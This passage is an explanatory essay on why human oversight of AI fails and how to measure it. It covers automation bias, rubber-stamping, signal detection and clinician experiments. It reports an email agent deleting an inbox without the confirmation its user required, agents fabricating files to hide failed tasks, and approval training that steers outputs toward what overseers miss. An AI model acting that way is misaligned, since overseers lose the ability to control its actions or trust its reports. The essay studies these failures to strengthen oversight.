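# Human oversight of AI: how it fails, how a machine can defeat it, and how to check that it works

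## What human oversight requires and the two ways it fails

Human oversight of AI means assigning a person to watch an AI system in use and step in when it goes wrong. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems the Act classes as high-risk, and companies that sell AI agents build approval prompts into their products for much the same purpose.

Breast-screening software marks suspicious regions on a mammogram, and a human reader decides whether to call the patient back. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) gave ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme 60 cases to read unaided, and then the same 60 six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. They included 14 cancers that the tool missed. The median reader found 71% of these cancers when reading alone, about ten of the fourteen, but only 39% with the tool, five or six of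 the fourteen. On 14 healthy cases where the tool raised a false alarm, readers did somewhat better with it than without. This was a pilot, as AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* notes, with far more AI errors in the set than a clinic would meet, so 39% should not be taken as an estimate of ordinary practice. A qualified person looked at every image in both rounds, so a hospital's records would show complete human review each time, even though the median detection rate for cancers the tool missed nearly halved when readers used it.

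*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. It consists of monitoring and intervening. Monitoring means observing what the system does and comparing it with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold or a professional norm. Psychologists model this as signal detection, or picking out real trouble from noise. Intervening means acting on what monitoring finds, such as by correcting an output, halting a process, escalating a case or sending the system back for retraining. A colleague who happens to glance at the screen is not providing oversight, because oversight is deliberate and someone has to assign and train the overseer. Gaube and colleagues judge its effectiveness by whether harms become less likely or less severe.

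### Approving, supervising and reviewing in aggregate

The word "oversight" covers arrangements that differ a good deal in what the overseer has to do. In one, usually called "human in the loop", nothing takes effect until a person approves it. In another, "human on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar, draws this distinction and adds that monitoring may cover every output or only samples. A person may also review weeks of results together and change the system or the rules for its use.

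A hospital can use several kinds of oversight at once. In a worked example from Gaube and colleagues, an AI tool scores head scans for bleeding. The radiologist overrides wrong scores for individual patients, a clinical safety officer tracks false alarms across many patients, and a governance committee may restrict the tool to certain patient groups. (Their paper includes a template for documenting such arrangements.) Reviewing many cases together can reveal a pattern that no single case shows, such as unfairness to one group, but it comes too late to help patients whose scans the tool has already misread.

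Approval is probably the safest form of oversight for any single case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the strongest form but also the slowest, and says it weakens as volume rises. It also claims that step-by-step approval is inherently impossible for an agent, meaning software that plans and carries out a long task by itself. That seems too strong, since coding agents have asked for permission before individual commands. Still, what happened to those permissions, described below, largely supports the concern.

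A supervisor with the power to stop a system needs time to act between the error and the harm. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give the example of a car's low-level fuel injection control, which runs too quickly for anyone to supervise in real time, so engineers set its limits beforehand. Manheim and Homewood would call setting those limits "control" and keep "oversight" mainly for later review and governance. Gaube and colleagues use "oversight" more broadly, to include a person intervening in real time.

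### The four conditions

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They propose four conditions as jointly necessary and sufficient for a person to do that reliably.

Causal power means that the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. How much is enough depends on the setting. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone checking an AI ranking of university applicants may need only the freedom to disregard it and report the fault. A spectator lacks causal power, and so does a person whose options only seem to work, such as pressing a broken stop button or raising objections that everyone in the workplace ignores by default. Sterz and colleagues call these pseudo-options. An option that works still gives the overseer causal power even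 if it is unattractive, such as pressing a button that halts a whole production line, which may be costly.

Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, was at home in February 2026 when she lost control of OpenClaw, an agent that manages email and calendars. She had told it to confirm before acting, but it started deleting her inbox without asking, and she could not stop it from her phone. Ahmed (2026) recounts in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that she had to run to the computer hosting it. Her instruction and her phone had both looked like controls, but she could stop the agent only with physical access to the computer.

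Epistemic access means knowing well enough, though not necessarily perfectly, what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and where each would lead. An operator who has a few seconds to react to a warning may have causal power without epistemic access, because the button works but the operator has no idea whether to press it.

Self-control means that the overseer can decide on any available course of action and then carry it out. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, whose self-control suffers because the job is so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. Severe lack of sleep would impair it too. Acting quickly is compatible with self-control, so a worker who hits the stop button by reflex, milliseconds before a robot would injure a colleague, still counts as self-controlled.

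An overseer has fitting intentions when they want to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other people's interests. A racist who oversees an admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly may have all the power, knowledge and composure the job requires, but their oversight is worse than none. Less extreme cases are surely more common. For example, a manager may have to guard a hiring process against unfairness and also invite only the strongest-looking candidates, and those duties can conflict.

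Skill affects oversight through the other four conditions, so it is not listed as a fifth. A competent person is more likely to see what is wrong and to use the available controls well.

On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also what make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a responsible one with fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues warn against reading this as a legal test. But it does imply, uncomfortably for organisations, that writing someone's name on a form cannot make them morally responsible for a harm they had no means to see or prevent. Gaube and colleagues describe this arrangement, in which people are held responsible without having agency and everyone else has an illusion of control.

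### Why effectiveness comes in degrees

The definitions use words like "sufficient" and "fitting", and Sterz and colleagues defend this vagueness as intentional. Different settings call for different amounts of knowledge and power, so the same conduct may be adequate for one system and inadequate for another. One overseer can also be better placed than another. When Sterz and colleagues call someone "effective" without qualification, they mean effective enough for the context.

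Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough to meet each condition. That is reasonable in a conceptual analysis, but most practical disputes will start there, because a company and its critics can accept all four conditions and still disagree about whether eight seconds per case satisfies them. Sterz and colleagues also judge oversight by the overseer's situation, which is different from judging it by reduced harm. If a system almost never errs, little harm will occur even while the overseer is asleep, but that is due to the system's reliability and will last only until its first serious error.

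### How the person fails

Oversight can fail because of the person or because of the machine. As a rough test, the person failed if someone alert, trained and well-meaning, in the same position with the same time and controls, would have caught the error. Otherwise, the machine defeated the person. The mammography readers' errors were mostly human failures by this test, since the median reader had found ten of the fourteen cancers without help. That reasoning does not cover the four cancers this reader missed even unaided.

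An inattentive overseer loses self-control and, with it, epistemic access. The extreme form of inattention is rubber-stamping, which means approving outputs without examining them. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites officers who approved the outputs of an AI targeting system in as little as twenty seconds, chiefly to confirm one demographic characteristic. There is better data from coding, where Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most of the commands were presumably harmless. But in a study of 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic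 was arguing for an automated check to replace the prompts, and the testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own code, but neither point explains the decline within sessions.

Deference is a subtler failure. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of searching for evidence oneself. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that researchers first described the bias in aviation. It can remove epistemic access even when a person is working hard. The mammography readers examined each case and still found fewer of the unmarked cancers. Sterz and colleagues observe that the bias becomes more likely as a system becomes more reliable, since it is then rational to direct one's attention elsewhere.

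Some people defer to an AI even when they know better. In the simulation study *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists saw wrong AI estimates. In 19.4% of the cases where a trainee had put the scan in the correct diagnostic category, the trainee still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the AI. Lack of knowledge cannot fully explain this, because the trainees had categorized those scans correctly. It looks more like a loss of self-control, or perhaps of fitting intentions if following the AI felt easier to defend.

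The opposite mistake is the wrong override, where a person rejects a correct output. It usually reflects poor epistemic access, though Sterz and colleagues mention people in badly designed jobs who override outputs to feel needed. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that second readers were more likely to overturn a mistaken first opinion when it came from the AI than when it came from a colleague, with about twice the odds of reaching the correct decision. But they also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged, so general suspicion of the AI is not a solution to deference.

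An overseer who lacks skill has less epistemic access from the start of the shift. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced readers were wrong more than half the time when the AI was. Lack of will, finally, is the absence of fitting intentions, and it need not involve malice. If overseers must write a report for every override, some will let a doubtful output pass.

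### How the machine defeats the person

Some errors are beyond what an overseer can judge, however diligent they are. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a language model that changes code in a complex system, where even the active developers often do not understand what a change will affect. The overseer in this case lacks epistemic access. Manheim and Homewood point out that further review can make up for a reviewer's slips, but not for understanding that the reviewers lack.

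Training can also fit a model's output to the overseer's weaknesses. Developers commonly use approval training, in which a model learns from human judgements of its outputs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a loop that could follow. A tired overseer approves explanations because they read fluently, training treats those approvals as success, and the next version produces more confident summaries and plans that are easier to skim. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the overseer feels increasingly well informed while seeing less of what matters. Mitchell and colleagues infer this risk from related findings, such as users' preference for models that flatter them, and have not measured it in a deployed agent.

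Deception directly undermines an overseer's epistemic access. The same paper cites work in which agents that could not complete a task hid this by substituting other sources for missing ones or fabricating files. Persuasion can also undermine fitting intentions, because an overseer who has the facts may still be persuaded to want the wrong thing.

Speed and volume weaken several of the conditions for oversight at once. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents act faster and in greater numbers than people can review, and warns that it may begin unnoticed, long before a failure gets through. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises a similar objection to a developer's written argument for a model's safety. It argues that the comparison with supervising human employees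 is weak when AI systems work faster, at greater scale and with errors that are more alike. Overseers lose knowledge first, then attention, and in extreme cases causal power as well, because nobody can use an override that is available for only a split second.

Nobody can stop or undo some actions once they begin, so an overseer may understand everything and still be helpless. Yue knew what was happening to her email. Her case also shows that a machine can defeat oversight without being hostile. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), she reported that during context compaction, when such software condenses its working text to save space, the agent lost her instruction to ask first and carried on without it. A fuel injector acts too fast for its driver to oversee, and it has no intent. Whether a machine has aims matters for predicting what it will do next, but an overseer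 can lose all four conditions even when the machine has no aims.

### Why a signature proves so little

All these failures can leave the same record, showing that someone reviewed and approved the output. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) call oversight "fictional human oversight" when the reviewer has no practical capacity for independent judgement. They point out that a high rate of unchanged approvals could equally mean that the model is good or that the review is a formality. Manheim and Homewood make a similar point about documentation. They say that stating a human is in the loop does not demonstrate supervision, and that the developer must justify why the method is adequate for the risk.

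Counting rejections doesn't show whether a reviewer is catching errors either. Suppose a system gets three outputs wrong in every hundred. A careful reviewer rejects those three. A bored one rejects three at random and, on average, lets nearly all of the errors through. Both have signed a hundred times, and both have a rejection rate that matches the system's error rate. Telling them apart requires independent knowledge of which outputs were wrong.

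## The theory of when a person can catch a machine's errors

The careful reviewer and the bored one both reject three outputs in every hundred, so telling them apart takes two measures. The detection rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and the false override rate, F, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects. The careful reviewer has an H of 100% and an F of 0%. The bored one rejects at random, so both rates are about 3%.

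Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that effective oversight depends on reliably detecting errors, meaning inaccurate or unfair outputs. They propose analysing this detection with signal detection theory, treating the machine's error as the signal.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Suppose each output gives the reviewer some impression of how wrong it looks. Errors look worse on average, but some look fine, and some correct outputs look odd. The reviewer picks a point on this scale and rejects everything beyond it. If the impressions from wrong and correct outputs form two bell curves of the same width, then H and F are enough to work out two properties of the reviewer. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the formulas:

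d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It gives 0 for 50%, about 0.25 for 60% and about −1.64 for 5%.

Sensitivity, d' (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. When d' is zero, the reviewer cannot tell errors from correct work. The decision threshold, c, is how bad an output must look before the reviewer rejects it. A threshold of zero lies midway between the peaks, a positive one means the reviewer is reluctant to reject, and a negative one means the reviewer rejects readily. Someone who catches 60% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of correct outputs has a d' of about 1.9 and a c of about 0.7.

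Giving reviewers better information may raise their sensitivity, while telling them to be more careful may only move their threshold, so that they catch more errors but also reject more correct work. Benk and Miller had 290 people judge whether a set of words contained a given theme, some with advice from an AI. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups, but people who received advice needed less evidence to say a theme was present. People who knew more about the task were more sensitive, but their knowledge did not affect their threshold.

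In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's criteria. The models were always shown the customer review that revealed the problem. They caught at least 99% of the errors, even when the recommendation came with a long account of how carefully someone had verified it. But longer accounts lowered some models' threshold for rejecting a recommendation, so they wrongly rejected more of the correct ones. In the most susceptible model, the share of correct recommendations rejected rose from 58% to 96%. Because the evidence was always visible, the study provides little evidence about errors that a system conceals.

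A higher threshold for overriding a good machine is not necessarily a bias. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) considers a person and an alarm system that both judge whether a signal is present. It reports that the person does best with two thresholds, accepting weaker evidence of a signal when the alarm has sounded than when it has not. Whether a person shows automation bias depends on how far the threshold moves and whether they still look at the evidence.

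Both rates also require an agreed right answer. A scan has one, though it may not be known until later. For fairness, Langer and colleagues accept that someone must choose a standard before anyone can count unfair outputs. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) considers a hiring system whose supplier sets a minimum selection rate for minority groups, and asks whether the employer's overseer would be bound by that idea of fairness. If the supplier and the overseer hold different standards, the same override can count as a caught error under one and a false override under the other.

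### When review creates more errors than it fixes

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, 2% of them wrong, and the reviewer described above checks them all. The reviewer catches 120 of the 200 errors but also rejects 490 (5%) of the 9,800 correct outputs. If each of those 490 rejections turns a right answer into a wrong one, 570 outputs are wrong after review (80 missed errors and 490 new ones), compared with 200 without review.

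The general rule follows directly. Out of every N outputs, with a system error rate of p, the reviewer fixes N·p·H errors and creates N·(1 − p)·F. Review reduces the number of errors only if

F < H · p / (1 − p)

For a reviewer who catches 60% of errors, the limit on false alarms is about 1.2% of correct outputs when the system is wrong 2% of the time. If the system's error rate falls to 0.2%, the limit falls to 0.12%, or about one correct output in 830. To break even, this reviewer needs a sensitivity (d') of about 2.5 with the first system and about 3.3 with the second, so a more accurate system is harder to improve by review.

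Making the reviewer more reluctant to override helps only a little. If missed errors and false overrides are equally bad, the best threshold is the natural logarithm of (1 − p)/p, divided by d'. For our reviewer, that means raising c from 0.7 to about 2.05. The reviewer then catches only 27 of the 200 errors and creates 13, leaving 186. This 7% improvement is the most that a reviewer with this sensitivity can achieve. With the better system, the best threshold catches only about one error in a hundred.

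Review is easier to justify when a missed error is much worse than a false override, as in cancer screening. If a miss is k times as bad, the limit on F becomes k times as high. In the first example, review is worthwhile once a miss is more than about four times as bad as a false override. If it is fifty times as bad, the best threshold is close to zero, and the reviewer would catch 83% of errors and wrongly reject 17% of correct outputs.

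Tests of oversight can hide this problem by including far more errors than the reviewer would meet at work. On a test where half the items are wrong, like the one Chen and colleagues used, an overseer that caught every error but rejected 58% of correct work would be right 71% of the time. If only 2% of items were wrong, the same overseer would be right 43% of the time, while one that approved everything would be right 98% of the time.

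All these calculations assume that rejecting a wrong output makes it right and rejecting a correct one makes it wrong. That is true of a yes-or-no decision in which the reviewer's answer replaces the machine's, but it fits other work poorly. Someone who spots a faulty diagnosis may replace it with another faulty one, and a programmer who needlessly rewrites good code may well write good code again. The number of errors therefore also depends on what happens after a rejection. If a second look restored nine out of ten of the correct outputs that our reviewer rejected, only 49 new errors would remain, and the total would be 129 instead of 570.

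### What a person who can only approve or reject contributes

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies these arrangements using computability theory, the mathematics of what programs can compute. It models the machine as a program that sometimes pauses to query an outside source, called an oracle, and the human as that oracle. A query counts as "real" only if different answers can lead to different outputs. The human can also halt the program at any query, but halting does not count as an output.

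Chiodo and colleagues call an arrangement trivial monitoring if it involves no real consultation, as when a route planner offers one route that the driver can take or ignore. In endpoint action, the human makes a single real choice at the end, as when the planner offers several routes and the driver picks one. Involved interaction has more than one real consultation, with no limit fixed in advance. For example, the planner might prompt the driver to enter when they have to arrive and what they need to carry, and end up suggesting the train.

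Under trivial monitoring, the person has no influence on what the machine computes, only on whether its result takes effect. This is probably less influence than most people imagine when they hear that a human is in the loop, but it also limits the damage the person can do. If a rejection simply stops the output, our reviewer stops 120 wrong outputs and 490 correct ones, and releases 9,390, of which 80 are wrong. The error rate among released outputs falls from 2% to 0.85%. In this arrangement, it falls whenever H is greater than F, a condition much easier to meet than the break-even rule. The drawback is that 490 correct outputs never take effect, which may matter little for advertisements but be terrible for ambulance dispatches.

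If the system tries again after each rejection until the reviewer approves, the only loss is time. About 85 of the final 10,000 outputs would then be wrong, if each attempt is independent of the last. Retrying helps much less when the system repeats the same mistake.

Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because it gives people more chances to notice problems and use their own judgement. They also accept that it makes the system less predictable and makes it less clear who is responsible for the result. They point out that twenty yes-or-no questions are computationally equivalent to one choice from a list of over a million options, but their mathematics leaves out the fact that nobody could use such a list. Their classification also doesn't include H or F. More consultations let a competent person contribute more, but they also give a tired or mistaken person more opportunities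 to spoil a correct result.

### What happens to the reviewer as the machine improves

The break-even rule treats H as fixed while p falls. There are reasons to expect H to fall too, even among sensible people.

Checking takes time. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who looks for an error in a draft. If the draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. The worker weighs the time spent checking against the time lost if the error gets through. Below a certain error rate, checking is not worth the time. In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes on average to find and 10 to repair, while missing it loses 600 minutes later. Checking is then worthwhile only if the error rate is above 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%.

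Above that rate, a worker who knows how often the machine errs lets through errors at a constant 0.85%, however good the machine is. A better machine only shortens the checking, from about 12 minutes per draft when it is wrong 10% of the time to about 4 when it is wrong 2% of the time. Faster checking would let fewer errors through, only 0.17% if errors took one minute to find instead of five. The rate is exactly constant only because of the assumed search curve, and Lijo reports that it varies under other curves. Counting false overrides, which Lijo leaves out, would make checking look even worse.

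Trusting the machine too much wastes more time than trusting it too little. In this example, a worker who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are loses about 34 minutes per draft, including time lost later to missed errors, provided the true error rate is above 8.5%. A worker who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are loses about 7 minutes.

The way reviewers are paid can weaken checking further. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) models a reviewer who is paid for each correct final output and whose effort cannot be observed. Effort changes the result only when the machine is wrong, so the expected reward for a little more effort is proportional to the machine's error rate, p. Under this scheme, if errors become ten times rarer, the employer must pay at least roughly ten times as much to keep the reviewer working equally hard. The paper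 proves that no payment scheme based only on accuracy fully avoids the problem, although under some schemes the required payment grows more slowly. It proposes planting errors and paying a bonus for catching them, so that the reward no longer depends on how often the machine fails. The model leaves out professional pride and fear of harming a patient, which presumably keep many reviewers careful, but it describes piece-rate data labelling fairly well.

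Skill may fade as well. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models people who learn from handling the machine's failures and lose skill when they leave the work to it. The less often the machine fails, the larger the share of the work they must do themselves to stay competent. If half the work is enough at one failure rate, they must do about 91% when the machine fails a tenth as often. People probably also learn something from checking correct outputs. That weakens the effect, but in the model it disappears only if people learn as much from a correct output as from a failure.

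### How selection favours errors the reviewer misses

So far, every error has been equally hard to catch on average, but real errors vary in difficulty. Suppose a system makes 100 errors, of which 70 are obvious and 30 are subtle. If the reviewer catches 90% of the obvious errors (63) and 20% of the subtle ones (6), the overall catch rate is 69%.

Now suppose the developers fix every kind of error that the reviewer reports, and the rest remain in the next version. That leaves 31 errors, 7 obvious and 24 subtle. The same reviewer, working just as hard, catches about 11 of them, or 36%. After another round, the catch rate is about 22%, and it keeps falling towards 20%, the rate for subtle errors. The rate falls even though the reviewer is no worse, because the remaining errors are the ones this reviewer tends to miss.

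This can happen without any intent to deceive. It can result from ordinary debugging, from customers abandoning products with visible faults, or from approval training, which rewards whatever the human judge accepts (experiments on this are covered later). Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, describes the underlying problem with two terms. If reviewers see V outputs, a share p of which are wrong, and detect a share d of the errors, then the institution's feedback responds to the V·p·d detected errors. The V·p·(1 − d) missed errors lead to no correction, at least until their consequences appear.

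In the example, selection also makes the system safer by cutting its errors from 100 to 31. But anyone who still relies on the 69% detection rate measured at launch will badly underestimate the risk that remains in the next version. If use of the system triples between the two versions, about as many errors will occur as before, but nearly twice as many will get past the reviewer.

### When checking is easier than producing

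A reviewer can have high sensitivity without being able to do the machine's job. Finding the two large prime numbers that multiply to a given number can be extremely hard, but anyone with a calculator can multiply two proposed factors and check the result. A reader who could not have found a useful legal case can still look up whether it exists and contains the quoted passage. In both examples, the output includes something the reviewer can check conclusively, and checking it takes less skill than finding it.

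The advantage disappears when the claim is that nothing is wrong or missing. One failing test proves that a program has a bug, but a few passing tests do not prove that it has none. To check whether a summary of a 300-page file leaves out something important, a person may have to read the file. There may also be no way to tell at the time whether a forecast or a recommended treatment is right, so the reviewer can only form a separate opinion. Manheim and Homewood give another example of work that is hard to check, code changes in a system that its own developers do not fully understand.

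What the person has to do about an error also matters. Chiodo and colleagues examined a published list of ten common designs for human involvement and found none in which the person aborts a task instead of correcting it. A person who has to make the correction effectively needs to be as capable as the machine at the original task, even though recognising the error might have been enough.

Time limits can remove an advantage that reviewers have in principle. Naito's condition for real review is that reviewers have at least as much time as the number of outputs multiplied by the time each one needs. Otherwise, some outputs go unchecked or all of them get less attention. On Lijo's search curve with a five-minute average, reviewers who spend ten minutes on each output catch 86% of errors. If the volume doubles and they spend five minutes on each, they catch 63%. If they instead spent ten minutes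 on half the outputs and none on the rest, they would catch only 43%, so under that curve it is better to spread the time across all the outputs.

### Why a second reviewer may add little

How much a second reviewer helps depends on how often they miss the same errors as the first. When two reviewers each miss 40% of errors, 16% of errors get past both if their misses are independent, and 40% do if they miss exactly the same ones. Reviewers are more likely to miss the same errors when they have the same training, look at the same screen or read the same misleading explanation from the machine.

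Reviewers' misses may not be independent even if the reviewers never influence each other. Suppose 70% of errors are obvious and 30% are subtle, and two reviewers each catch 90% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. Each misses 31% of all errors. If their misses were independent, 9.6% of errors would get past both, but about 20% do because both find the subtle ones difficult.

Suppose two independent reviewers, each with the 60% and 5% rates used above, check the 10,000 outputs, and either can override the machine. Together they catch 168 errors but create about 955 by overriding correct outputs, so nearly 990 wrong outputs remain. If both must agree to an override, they catch only 72 errors but create about 25, and roughly 150 remain. This is the first yes-or-no override arrangement in this section that clearly leaves fewer errors than no review. It does so only because the reviewers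 rarely make the same false override. Two reviewers with identical judgement would leave 570 errors under either rule.

Adding a different kind of check can help more than improving an existing one. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of food-assistance payments in the United States, in which an AI flags suspected errors for people to correct. Even if the AI flagged every error of the types it could detect, reviewing its flags alone would bring 21 jurisdictions to the target. Adding ordinary human review of unflagged cases would raise the number to 27, because people could find types of error that the AI could not.

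### Must a less capable overseer lose?

There is a strong argument that human review is hopeless once machines are better than people at the task. Suppose the reviewer answers each yes-or-no question independently, with accuracy a, and overrides the machine whenever they disagree. Then H equals a and F equals 1 − a, and the break-even rule reduces to a > 1 − p, which means the reviewer must be more accurate than the machine. The final answer is always the reviewer's own, so a reviewer less accurate than the machine can only lower the accuracy of the result.

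For that way of reviewing, the argument is correct, even when the reviewer is confident. Imagine 1,000 cases in which a person is 95% sure of the answer and is right in 950. A very good machine gives the same answer as the person in 940 cases, and both are right. They disagree in the other 60, where the machine is right 50 times and the person 10 times. The person's 95% confidence is accurate across all 1,000 cases, but if they overrode the machine whenever they disagreed, they would be wrong five times out of six.

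In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider judges whose stated probabilities are calibrated, meaning that things they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. They prove that any fixed rule for combining such judgements into yes-or-no answers will, in some situations, do worse than the least accurate judge, unless it essentially always follows the same judge. But if a person is calibrated and overrides the machine only when certain, every override is correct, however much better the machine is on average. A weaker overseer can therefore safely catch obvious errors. Peng and colleagues add that combining judgements can also succeed if the judges are independent, or if someone has data on when each is right given what the other says.

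The strong claim is too general, because an overseer does not have to out-think the machine on every case. Checkable evidence is probably the best reply to it. If the system must supply a proof, a source or a test result, a much weaker person may become nearly certain about some errors. Another machine could also help to find errors. *Can we trust the judge*, a forum post, discusses training one AI to expose flaws in another's answers that a human judge might miss. The person would then have to assess one alleged flaw, which is usually easier than searching a whole answer, although two similar models may miss the same flaws. Evidence is a weak reply where it is unavailable, or where the system can choose which evidence the person sees.

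Reversible actions also help because they let the overseer judge results as well as plans. An overseer might be unable to predict that a change to a website will break its payment page, but can see that payments have stopped and restore the old version. A system that moves email to a recoverable folder for thirty days gives its user thirty days to notice a mistake. However, some harms take longer than that to show, and others, such as a leaked secret, cannot be reversed.

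Limits set in advance do not require anyone to recognise an error as it happens. An agent that can spend at most $100 cannot lose $10,000, whether or not its overseer understands its reasoning. Naito proposes that institutions similarly cap how much work they admit for review. If the load grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by only 2.6 years. However, a cap makes people with legitimate submissions wait.

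Such limits work only if the system cannot change or lose them. Summer Yue's agent lost her instruction to ask first, but a restriction enforced by the email server would have remained. The limits must also cover combinations of actions, because a cap of $100 per payment still permits a hundred payments of $100. A more capable system may find a way to cause harm that the people who set the limits never considered, so the strong claim is still partly right.

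## Experiments on people supervising faulty AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated an AI tool for screening heart sounds that worked well at first and then failed, to find out whether physicians would notice. Thirty physicians and 18 final-year medical students each classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The AI's recommendations were right for 90% of the first block, 60% of the second, 50% of the third and none of the fourth. The researchers had told everyone that the AI was 96% accurate in validation. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the image of a different recording, as an extra clue that the system was malfunctioning.

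Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants caught 58% of the AI's errors, compared with the 50% they would have caught by guessing. Their trust in the system fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. After the experiment, 6 of the 48 participants reported noticing that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

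Half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's recommendation, and could then revise their answer. Their first answers were about equally accurate throughout, which suggests that neither tiredness nor harder recordings caused the fall. Yet in the last block, their revised answers were right only 52% of the time, compared with 65% in the group that saw the AI's recommendation first. The AI was always wrong in that block, so anyone who changed an answer to agree with it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

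These participants also lost confidence in their own first judgements before they lost trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led them to doubt themselves instead of the faulty AI.

In the first block, the AI alone would have scored 90%, but the participants using it scored 81%. They must have rejected between 10% and 21% of its correct recommendations, depending on how often they caught its one error. By the break-even rule in the previous section, their review did more harm than good. In the later blocks they did better than the AI but worse than people working unaided. Schlicker and colleagues propose that oversight could count as successful if the person and the AI together beat the AI alone, or if they at least do no worse than the person alone. The participants did not meet the first standard in the first block, when the AI was good, or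 the second standard in the later blocks, when it was bad.

The experiment always presented the blocks in the same order and paired the mismatched images with the worst advice, which makes the causes of the errors harder to separate. The mismatch alone probably did not cause them, because unaided accuracy held up in that block too. Experience made no detectable difference, but only 11 of the 48 participants were experienced doctors.

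### When outcomes contradict the AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless. After each decision, the screen showed whether the patient had recovered, which should make a faulty AI easier to catch.

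In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. On average, each physician therefore withheld an effective drug from about ten patients because of a meaningless label, and about five of those patients stayed ill as a result. The physicians then rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but the average was 69.5 for patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the others.

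The drug had no effect in the second experiment, where 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 physicians still gave it to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47 respectively, although the correct rating was zero.

People who act on a label can miss the evidence against it. To learn whether a drug works, a physician has to see what happens to patients who do not get it, and in the first experiment the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated. A lack of untreated patients cannot be the whole explanation, though, because in the second experiment the average physician treated about 11 "low sensitivity" patients and left about 19 untreated. The treated and untreated patients recovered equally often, but the physicians still gave the drug a rating of 47.

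Vinas and colleagues concede that the physicians may have been reasonable to defer. They knew nothing about the disease, and in ordinary practice physicians learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This is a fair defence of their early decisions but a weaker one of their final ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes. It is also unclear how much the effect depended on attributing the labels to an AI. The same team had found a similar effect among internet users without presenting the labels as an AI's, and in the first of the new experiments the physicians' attitudes to AI made no detectable difference.

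### Overseers of a discriminatory AI

Unfairness is harder to spot than a wrong diagnosis, because one biased choice can look like any other. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) reports an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

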